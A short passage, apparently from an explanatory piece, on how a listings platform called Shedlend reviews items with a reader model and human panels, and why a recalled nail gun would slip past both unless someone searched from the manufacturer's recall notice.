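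Even a review of real cases can miss a gap. A listing for a recalled nail gun has the same photo and description as a listing for any other nail gun, so neither a reader model nor a person sorting past listings would notice anything unusual. If both panels had also forgotten recalls, Shedlend would have to start from the manufacturer's recall notice and search its listings for the recalled nail gun.
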